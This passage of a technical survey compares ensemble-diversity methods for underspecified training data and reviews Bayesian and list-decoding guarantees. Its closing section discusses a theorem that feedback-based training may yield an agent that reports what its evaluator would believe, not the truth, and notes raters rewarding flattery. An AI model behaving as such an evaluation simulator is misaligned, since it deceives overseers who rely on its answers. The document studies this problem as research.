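| Gradient penalty, 64 networks | 95.5 | 80.9 | 70.7 | 60.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 networks | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Best achievable | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

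Going from two DivDis heads to four raised every score. With two heads, three of the features scored well above 50 percent, so at least one head must have mixed two features. With four, there were enough heads for each feature to have its own, but the score for the vehicle rule stayed close to chance. On collages with twice the width and height, the two extra heads again raised the scores for house numbers (from 63.9 to 73.0 percent) and clothing (from 61.8 to 69.2 percent), but the vehicle score rose only from 51.7 to 52.7 percent.

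Going from eight networks to 96 with the gradient penalty added 12 points for clothing and 6 for vehicles, and most of that gain came by 32 networks. The scores for house numbers varied by 4 to 10 points between runs, so their changes across ensemble sizes mean little. Luck cannot explain the main result, because the best of 32 networks trained without the penalty stayed at about 50 percent on everything except the digit. But many of the extra networks were duplicates. Teney and colleagues found that even in large ensembles, more networks relied on the digit or the clothing than on the other two pictures.

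With four heads, DivDis averaged 73.5 percent across the features, about the same as eight separate networks, which averaged 73.7 percent. DivDis had roughly an eighth as many parameters in total.

### The "correct" number of heads

Lee and colleagues write that using the correct number of heads is crucial for DivDis. In the collage task that number is four, because the designers put in four features. Nobody has such a count for an ordinary dataset. Even in the collages, four is only the number of single-feature rules, and 16,384 rules over four yes/no features fit the training labels.

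The DivDis objective does not single out four either. Suppose a share $r$ of the target inputs resemble training inputs, so that every head gives them the training label. Let the outputs of $K$ heads be $\pm1$, each equally often, and let every pair of heads be independent. The average of $(h_1 + \dots + h_K)^2$ over the target data is then $K$, because the products of different heads average to zero. On the share $r$, all the heads agree and the square is $K^2$. Therefore $rK^2 \le K$, or

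$$K \le \frac{1}{r}.$$

The following calculation is not from the paper. In the collages, all four features agree in two of the sixteen combinations, so $r = 1/8$ and as many as eight heads can have a perfect score. One such set consists of the four features and the four products of three features. A designer who increased the number of heads until the diversity loss started to rise would stop at eight heads instead of four.

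Teney and colleagues warn that a network may mix the intended feature with proxies if there are too few networks, and that each may learn only part of the intended rule if there are too many. They found that using more than 64 networks seemed to help, but they can't guarantee that any number is enough.

### Two to sixty-four heads on photographs

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a harder version of Waterbirds, made by removing every training picture whose background did not match the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, so a head that uses only the background scores zero.

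With two heads each, DivDis reached 82.4 percent, an ordinary ensemble reached 34.8 percent, and the gradient penalty reached 33.4 percent, so ensemble size does not explain DivDis's advantage there. Picking the better member of the ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0 percent.

In 2023, Benoit and colleagues varied the number of heads on the same version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object. On Office-Home, they trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. The table shows the best head's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and overall accuracy on Office-Home.

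| Dataset and method | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

D-BAT keeps its earlier heads when it adds a new one, so its best score cannot fall. That score stayed at 57.1 percent even though the later heads scored lower. On Waterbirds, the third, fourth and fifth heads scored 45.0, 45.5 and 44.5 percent. DivDis trains all its heads together, so its best score can fall, and on Office-Home it fell slightly with each added head. On Waterbirds, the changes in its best score were smaller than the differences between repeated runs.

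Benoit and colleagues ran these tests with the second-best pretrained network for each method and dataset, and found that adding heads did not make up for the poorer network. They also gave DivDis up to 64 heads on Waterbirds, using ResNet50, a standard image network and the best one for this task. The best head's accuracy fell as the number of heads grew. They did not try 64 heads with D-BAT because it trains a full network for each head, which would have taken too much compute.

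With the gradient penalty, increasing the number of networks from eight to 64 also made little difference on photographs of people doing six activities, such as climbing. The test pictures showed the activities in unfamiliar places. The best of eight networks reached 66.8 percent and the best of 64 reached 67.1 percent. Without the penalty, the best of 64 reached 64.9 percent.

Teney and colleagues also checked whether their best networks had done well only by chance. From 64 networks trained with the penalty on photographs, cartoons and sketches, they picked the one that did best on paintings and tested it on another dataset. It ranked pictures containing a horse or a person above other pictures 79.7 percent of the time. A network chosen in the same way from 64 trained without the penalty did so 74.6 percent of the time, so the penalty also improved results on new data.

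### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network mattered far more than the number of heads. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, always with two heads. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for five of them. All the pretraining used ImageNet photographs. "Supervised" pretraining used the photographs' labels, while MoCo-v2 and MAE learn from the photographs alone.

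| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT's second head | DivDis's best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet50, supervised | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer, supervised | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |

On one dataset, replacing the best network with the second best lowered D-BAT's score by about 10 points and DivDis's by about 21. On Office-Home, the same change lowered D-BAT's score by 17 points and DivDis's by 15. No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor indicator of which network would do best. The MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the pretrained networks but was never the best for either method.

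Diversity and pretraining contributed differently on the two datasets. On Waterbirds, supervised pretraining alone gave ResNet50 30.1 percent accuracy, and disagreement without pretraining gave at most 25.0 percent, but combining them gave about 70 percent. On Office-Home, the best network reached 75.9 percent with ordinary training. D-BAT raised this to 79.2 percent and DivDis lowered it to 70.7 percent, so most of the accuracy there came from the pretrained network.

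Even details of the setup affected the score more than the number of heads did. DivDis with a pretrained ResNet50 scored 82.4 percent on Waterbirds in Lee and colleagues' experiments but 70.5 percent in the later comparison. The later comparison used another build of the dataset and left out the random alterations of training images that DivDis normally uses.

### Patterns that networks learn easily

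Diverse heads tend to follow patterns that the network can easily reproduce, whether or not they are intended. Benoit and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test, which measures how often retrained copies of a network agree, with a fully connected network and a vision transformer. Copies trained on the heads' labels agreed on 85 to 90 percent of held-out pictures, compared with 80 and 76 percent for copies trained on the intended labels. The heads' rules were thus easier to reproduce than the intended one, even though the heads were only 56 to 59 percent accurate.

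In a version of the test on the ordinary Waterbirds data, pretraining the ResNet50 heads slightly lowered agreement between copies, from 89 to 86 percent for D-BAT and from 91 to 86 percent for DivDis. But worst-group accuracy rose from 25.3 to 59.1 percent for D-BAT and from 28.9 to 81.3 percent for DivDis. High agreement therefore shows that a head has learned some regular pattern, but not whether that pattern is the intended one.

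A network's preference for certain patterns also interacts with the target data. In the CIFAR-10 task with two proxies, changing the target data reversed whether the fully connected network or ResNet18 succeeded. The reversal was milder when a vision transformer replaced the fully connected network. With one version of the target data, the transformer reached 76.4 percent accuracy and ResNet18 reached 58.1 percent. With the other, the transformer reached 68.1 percent and ResNet18 reached 79.0 percent. When the researchers changed the target data gradually from one version to the other, the accuracies also changed gradually.

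Benoit and colleagues built these datasets to produce a reversal, so we can infer little about natural data from the size of the effect. But the labelled training pictures and the number of heads stayed the same throughout, and success still depended on how well the network matched the target data.

### Why more heads added so little

One explanation is that the data leave no room for more independent heads. About half the Waterbirds target pictures have a background that matches the bird, so $r = 1/2$ and the limit $K \le 1/r$ allows only two independent heads. (The limit also holds for classes of unequal size if the matching pictures have the same class proportions as the whole set, as they do here.) A third DivDis head must depend partly on the others, misclassify pictures like those in training, or predict labels in the wrong proportions.

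All the heads agree on the matching half of the target pictures. On the other half, they disagree most when they split as evenly as possible between the two classes. Two heads can therefore agree on as few as 50 percent of the target pictures, but with five heads, the average agreement between pairs must be at least 70 percent, and with sixty-four, about 75 percent.

D-BAT has the same problem. Once two heads predict opposite classes for a picture, any class a third head predicts will match one of them. As calculated earlier, the third head's penalty is lower if it assigns equal probability to both classes than if it confidently agrees with either head. Heads that did this on mismatched pictures would have a worst-group accuracy near 50 percent, which is roughly what the third, fourth and fifth heads had.

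This cannot explain the flat curves on Office-Home, where a third head could predict any of the other 63 classes. The penalty may have been too weak there. Benoit and colleagues set D-BAT's weight to either 0.0001 or 0.1, compared with 5 in their experiments on joined digits and vehicles, and all five D-BAT heads scored within two points of one another.

DivDis may have got worse with many heads because training failed to reduce its diversity loss properly. Benoit and colleagues suspect this happens above about eight heads, because the loss is an average over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so separating two identical heads changes the average very little. They suggest penalising only the most similar pair. Teney and colleagues had tried something close to this with their gradient penalty, replacing the sum over pairs with a smooth version of the maximum, but it worked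 no better. Using the determinant of a similarity matrix didn't help either.

The order of training may also cause problems. Teney and colleagues first trained their networks one after another. On the collages, each new network used a slightly different pixel of the digit and never moved to another picture, even after a very large number of networks. The other pictures were still available, but a tiny change was enough to satisfy the gradient penalty. Training the networks in parallel worked much better. Pagliardini and colleagues found the opposite with D-BAT, which suggests that the best order depends on the penalty.

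The missing-feature explanation best fits the effect of pretraining. DivDis heads are single layers on a shared network, so adding a head adds no layers that could detect new features. If the shared network represents birds poorly, sixty-four heads have no better bird feature to use than two do. D-BAT's separate networks could each learn new features, but only from the same training pictures, in which the background already predicts every label.

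Retraining the last layer on labelled target pictures would show whether the network lacks the feature or has it but the heads don't use it. If the network lacks it, adding heads would not help.

### Results from 2026

Sequential training can eventually learn a harder feature if it blocks enough of the easy one. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, showed this on digits joined to cars and trucks, without any target data. The method trains a small network and finds the three most important input directions of each layer's weight matrix (its top singular vectors). It then trains a new network that cannot use those directions, adds that network's top directions to the blocked list, and repeats.

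The first networks relied entirely on the digit. When Yunis replaced each digit with one from the other class, their error rose to nearly 100 percent. Later networks used finer and finer details of the digit, and only the last ones relied heavily on the vehicle. Swapping the vehicles caused these last networks to err in more than 60 percent of cases. An ensemble that stopped after a few rounds would have included no network that relied on the vehicle. The later networks were less accurate on ordinary validation pictures, because the vehicles are harder to classify.

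The blocking method also mattered. When Yunis treated all of a matrix's weights as one long vector and required new updates to be perpendicular to it, the networks never learned the vehicle. With so many dimensions, a network can meet that requirement while barely changing what it does.

The blocking method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet18 networks on small ImageNet images, then fitted a linear classifier to their combined features for a different set of 100 classes. Accuracy was 29.8 percent with independently trained networks, 30.4 percent with the blocking method, and 35.7 percent with a penalty on similar internal representations. A single network four times as wide reached 25.1 percent, although it had more parameters than the ten small ones together. These figures measure how useful the networks' features are in combination, which is closer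 to measuring the span than to testing whether one head is good.

No diversity objective helped in Yunis's language experiments. Yunis trained ensembles of six small language models on simple stories and measured their average prediction loss on Simple English Wikipedia. Independently trained models had a loss of 7.68. Models trained with penalties on similar representations, penalties on similar outputs, or extra weight on words that earlier models predicted badly had losses between 7.65 and 7.72, which is within or close to the variation between runs. The penalty on representations made the models' internal activations less alike, but the gradients of their prediction losses stayed just as similar. Yunis concludes that training had satisfied the penalty without changing the models' predictions much.

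Adding heads to language models has also helped in other settings, with diminishing returns. In the reward model with 100 heads, the first 25 provided most of the gain. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses disagreement between heads to estimate a text classifier's uncertainty. The estimates improved with more heads, but five heads with different training settings did better than fifteen with identical settings.

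For images, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) varied the number of heads from two to seven in a system that flags unfamiliar remote-sensing pictures. With thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, the system wrongly accepted between 37 and 41 percent of unfamiliar ones at every ensemble size and penalty weight. Results varied about as much between training runs. Neither of these experiments tested whether any head had learned the intended rule, since detecting uncertainty requires only that the heads disagree on the right inputs.

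## Assumptions under which the intended hypothesis is provably in the set

The proofs for D-BAT and DivDis assume a task with only two features, and the farthest-first rule requires the ability to search the whole consistent set. Other guarantees need neither condition, but they rely on assumptions about how often training finds the intended rule, how much prior weight that rule has, or how the training inputs vary.

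### Enough independent runs

Suppose a single training run, with fresh random starting weights, ends within $\varepsilon$ of the intended hypothesis with probability $p$. Then $K$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^K \le e^{-pK}$. The ensemble therefore contains the intended hypothesis to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

$$K \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

Reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 30 runs if $p = 0.1$, 300 if $p = 0.01$ and 3 million if $p = 10^{-6}$. The formula does not depend on the size of the consistent set, so even a set with $10^{30}$ members is no obstacle if training usually ends in the right part of it.

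The bound still holds when the runs are not independent, as long as each new head has a probability of at least $p$ of landing near the intended hypothesis given that all earlier heads missed it. A good diversity method would raise this probability by steering new heads away from rules that earlier heads already found, as Yunis's blocking method did with the digits.

The weak point is that nobody knows $p$. Without target labels, designers cannot tell whether a run has succeeded, and even with labels, a series of failures only puts an upper bound on $p$. On the four-picture collages, none of the 32 networks trained without a penalty learned the vehicle rule, which shows with 95 percent confidence that $p$ was below about 9 percent. It could have been one in a billion, or it could have been 8 percent, in which case 38 runs would have been enough.

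It can also be zero. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with three yes/no features, every run that lasts long enough returns the same majority vote, so repeating the run adds no new predictors to the set.

### How likely training is to find a given function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) measured probabilities of this kind. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train neural networks.) For each of several two-class tasks, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopping each one as soon as it made no training errors. They counted how often the networks produced each labelling of a set of test inputs.

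These frequencies closely matched a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each labelling among networks with random weights that happen to fit the training data. The match held for several architectures and several variants of SGD. Among labellings that fit the training data, the posterior probability varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training mostly found the few with high probability, which tended to be simple and accurate.

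If training follows this posterior, ambiguous training data leave the odds between two rules unchanged. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights produce the labelling $f$, and $P(S)$ the probability that they fit the training data $S$. For every $f$ that fits,

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

so the ratio between two such labellings is the same as it was before training. Suppose random networks go by the ground a thousand times as often as they go by the animal. Training would then return the ground rule a thousand times as often too, and more pictures of cows on grass would not help. Here $p$ is below one in a thousand, so the sampling bound requires at least 3,000 runs.

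These measurements do not give a value of $p$ for a task with a proxy. The test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs, so the simple continuation of the training labels was usually the correct one. Counting also cannot measure probabilities much below one in a million, because a labelling that rare would probably not come up. However, $p$ is the total probability of all labellings within $\varepsilon$ of the intended one, which may be much larger than the probability of the intended labelling alone.

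Another approach estimates $p$ from volumes in weight space. Under what Scherlis and Belrose call the volume hypothesis, how often training produces a kind of network depends mainly on its loss and the share of weight space it occupies. They think the strictest version is probably false for real networks, but they endorse a weaker one that compares separate low-loss regions. If it holds, $p$ is roughly the volume of networks that fit the training data and are near the intended hypothesis, divided by the volume of all networks that fit the data.

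Their figure for the language model Pythia 31M is for random, untrained weights, so it is not an estimate of $p$. Calculating a useful $p$ from volumes would require both volumes in the ratio to be accurate to within a small factor. The simplest version of the estimator is typically too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know how accurate their improved version is. They suggest measuring the share of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would give $p$ almost directly.

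### Keeping every hypothesis with enough weight

A Bayesian learner can get a guarantee without relying on lucky runs. It starts by giving each hypothesis $h$ a prior weight $w(h)$, with the weights summing to 1. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior weights.

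Suppose the learner keeps a list of every hypothesis whose posterior weight is at least $\delta \times w(f^*)$, where $f^*$ is the intended hypothesis. If $f^*$ is in the class and describes how the data arise, it stays on the list forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. The list can never have more than

$$\frac{1}{\delta \, w(f^*)}$$

members, since their weights would otherwise add up to more than 1. With a prior weight of 1 percent and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 2,000 hypotheses.

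The proof follows the inverse of the intended hypothesis's weight, $W_t = 1/w_t(f^*)$, where $w_t$ is the posterior weight after $t$ observations. Let $P_*(z)$ be the probability that $f^*$ gives to the next observation $z$, and $m(z)$ the average probability over all hypotheses, weighted by $w_t$. The update rule gives

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \, \frac{m(z)}{P_*(z)}.$$

Since $z$ really does occur with probability $P_*(z)$, this factor cancels when we take the average:

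$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}] = \sum_{z:\,P_*(z)>0} P_*(z)\, W_t\, \frac{m(z)}{P_*(z)} = W_t \sum_{z:\,P_*(z)>0} m(z) \le W_t.$$

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the learner gives equal weight to "fair" and "90 percent heads". The inverse weight of "fair" starts at 2. It rises to 2.8 if the next flip is heads or falls to 1.2 if it is tails, so its expected next value is still 2.

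Ville's inequality (1939) states that a nonnegative supermartingale has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a share price that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5 percent chance of growing twentyfold, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling when it did. $W_t$ grows twentyfold when the weight of $f^*$ falls to a twentieth of its prior, so the probability that the weight ever falls that far is at most 5 percent.

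They also show that the bound cannot be much improved in general. Suppose the true hypothesis gives some first observation probability $\delta$, a rival predicts it with certainty, and the two agree about everything afterwards. That observation occurs with probability $\delta$, and when it does, the true hypothesis keeps only about a fraction $\delta$ of its weight and never recovers the rest.

The randomness comes from noise in the data. If each hypothesis assigns one definite label to every input and the training labels are correct, the learner works like a version-space algorithm and never eliminates the intended hypothesis, so its weight never falls below its prior. The threshold can then be $w(f^*)$ itself, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

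| Prior weight of the intended hypothesis | Longest list, correct labels | Longest list, noisy labels, $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 200 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 20 million |

If training draws from the posterior and the intended hypothesis has a posterior weight of 1 percent, the sampling bound gives a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 runs finds it. A list of all hypotheses with at least that weight also contains it and has at most 100 members.

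### Why ambiguous data do not break the bound

Two hypotheses that give the same probabilities to all the observations keep the same ratio of weights. If the animal rule starts with a weight of 1 percent and the ground rule with 20 percent, and training eliminates every other hypothesis, they end at about 5 and 95 percent. The animal rule stays on the list because the data never favour one rule over the other, but a learner that kept only the most probable hypothesis would discard it.

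In an AI safety example from Bengio and colleagues, one theory predicts whether an action causes harm, and another predicts whether someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at its prior value, and a low enough threshold very probably keeps both in the set. If the records become wrong, the observations follow the second theory, and the first loses weight. The guarantee therefore applies to the hypothesis that generates the labels, which is the intended one only while the labels are right.

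### Using the whole list

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses a version of this bound for a system that imitates a human demonstrator. The system ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Every model with a weight of at least $\alpha$ passes this test, so a true model with prior weight $w$ stays in the set with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The model ranked $n$th can pass only if $n \le 1/\alpha$, because each model above it has at least as much weight.

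The system then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, so it doesn't have to select one model. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

In a toy example, the system recommends restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. It has 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of roughly 12,300 recommendations each, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. The proven limit on requests for help is far weaker. With two actions, a prior weight of 1 percent and $\alpha = 0.0005$, it allows the cubes of the probabilities of asking to add up to about $4 \times 10^{13}$. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate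 and do not know whether it can be improved.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same set to an AI agent's proposed actions. If the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least the true probability, so a guardrail can reject actions for which this maximum is too high. They tested the guardrail on a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 hypotheses about the rewards. A reward that is too high causes an explosion, which ends the game. Explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was near 1 and rare when it was small, but with a small $\alpha$ the guardrail rejected almost every action.

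The limit on the size of the list has no effect in either example. If $M$ hypotheses have equal prior weight, the limit is $M/\delta$, which is more than the whole class. It helps only when the prior gives the intended hypothesis more than $1/\delta$ times its equal share. Designers who want a short list must therefore already have good reason to favour the intended hypothesis over most of its rivals.

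### Why the conditions are hard to meet

The threshold depends on the prior weight of a hypothesis that nobody has identified. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating that weight. If designers guess that it is 1 percent when it is really 0.01 percent, and set the threshold for a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound on that chance becomes 500 percent, which guarantees nothing.

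A very broad class is more likely to include the truth, but leaves less weight for each member. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the class could contain every linear-time program, with the weight halving for each extra bit of program length. A 50-bit program would then have a weight of about $10^{-15}$, so the list could contain up to about $2 \times 10^{16}$ programs at $\delta = 0.05$. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

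A narrow class may not contain the truth, and then even the best approximation is not guaranteed to stay in the set. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a class of only two hypotheses, such as "60 percent heads" and "40 percent heads". Both are equally close to the truth. The logarithm of the ratio between their weights is a random walk with no drift, so each weight gets arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. Any fixed threshold on the weights therefore eventually removes each hypothesis.

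Exact inference is the other obstacle. Rescaling the weights requires a sum over all hypotheses, and no one can compute this sum for the functions that a large neural network can represent. If an approximation is known to understate the weight of the intended hypothesis by at most a factor of ten, dividing the threshold by ten keeps the guarantee but makes the longest possible list ten times longer. If the approximation gives the intended hypothesis no weight, every threshold above zero will exclude it.

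Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior. They list the network's errors as an open problem and say that finding the set of top hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a later research plan, proposes building an AI system around such estimates. Its training objective has a single optimum, at which the network gives the correct probabilities, so more computing power should bring the network closer to them. Designers cannot infer from this how far a particular trained network is from the optimum, and a rare but intended hypothesis could still be missing.

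### When only some of the data follow the intended rule

The Bayesian guarantee requires a correct description of how all the labels arise. List-decodable regression instead assumes that a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, possibly a small minority, follow the intended rule and that the rest can be arbitrary. For instance, one in five people who rate a chatbot's answers might judge quality, while the others judge length or flattery or click at random. No algorithm can always tell which group is right, so the goal is a short list of rules that includes one close to the intended rule.

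In 2019 Sushrut Karmalkar, Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari gave an algorithm for linear rules whose list has on the order of $1/\alpha$ members, whatever the number of dimensions. The intended rule predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^* \cdot x$, with little noise. The inputs that follow it must be anti-concentrated, meaning that for every direction $v$, only a small share of them have $v \cdot x$ close to zero. Inputs from a standard Gaussian satisfy this condition. The algorithm needs a form of the condition that it can verify efficiently.

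A counting argument shows where $1/\alpha$ comes from. Suppose each candidate rule fits its own group of examples, a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and the inputs in each group are anti-concentrated. Two rules $w$ and $w'$ can both fit an example only if $(w - w') \cdot x$ is close to zero. If the rules are far apart, this is true of few examples, so the groups barely overlap. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and overlaps of at most 0.25 percent of the data, twelve groups would cover at least

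$$12 \times 0.1 - 66 \times 0.0025 = 1.035$$

times the data, where 66 is the number of pairs. That is impossible, so there are at most eleven such rules.

If the intended feature $x_1$ and a proxy $x_2$ are always equal in training, anti-concentration fails as badly as possible, because every training input has $v \cdot x = 0$ in the direction $v = (1, -1)$. The rules $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ all fit every training example, as do infinitely many others, some of them arbitrarily far apart, so no finite list comes close to all of them. This happens even when $\alpha = 1$ and every label is correct.

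List decoding separates groups of examples that follow different rules. A perfect proxy creates a different kind of ambiguity, because every example then follows several rules at once. Karmalkar and colleagues prove that some form of anti-concentration is necessary, so even a better algorithm would need some version of this condition. Designers could meet it by collecting inputs on which the features vary separately, even if most of the labels were unreliable.

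Running time is another limitation. For Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, it is about $(d/\alpha)$ raised to a power of order $1/\alpha^8$, which is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed $\alpha$ but impractical when $\alpha$ is small.

### A limit on training from feedback

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on training from feedback about behaviour. They consider an AI agent that answers questions, including questions about facts its developers cannot observe. An honest agent gives the answer that is most likely according to its own model of the world, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator would consider most likely.

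In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every training label is right. An agent that predicts whether the code is correct therefore behaves the same in training as an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict. They differ later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other data. If the training strategy does not favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator, which tries to match the evaluator on all data, instead of an honest agent. The proof shows that giving the true answer and matching the evaluator lead to the same optimal behaviour in training.

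"Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training could return any of these agents. The theorem depends mainly on this assumption, but the paper's abstract omits it and states the result as "no strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent". If developers could show that a network's inductive bias always favoured honesty, their strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

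The theorem concerns the single agent that a training strategy returns, so it does not rule out a set that contains an honest agent. The honest agent and the simulator are both optimal in training, so both belong to the consistent set, and an ensemble with one of each contains the intended hypothesis. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee that training returns an honest agent. If each independent run had a 10 percent chance of producing one, thirty runs would have about a 96 percent chance of producing at least one.

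The argument extends to a strategy that returns $K$ agents and is indifferent between all groups of $K$ agents that are optimal in training. One such group consists of $K$ copies of the simulator. Requiring the agents to disagree on new questions would exclude the copies, but not a group of agents that are dishonest in different ways.

Choosing the right agent is also harder here than in the cow and camel example. When code has a subtle bug, the engineer agrees with the simulator and marks the honest agent wrong, so more labels from the same engineer favour the simulator. Choosing correctly requires evidence that does not depend on the engineer's opinion, such as running the code until it fails.

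Another theorem in the paper applies to sets of any size. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, then under some technical conditions every agent with optimal training performance is dishonest. An ensemble whose heads all fit the labels perfectly then cannot include an honest agent, as is also the case when raters prefer flattery. Allowing a training error $\tau$ larger than the share of wrong labels would admit the honest agent, along with every other predictor whose training error is at most $\tau$.
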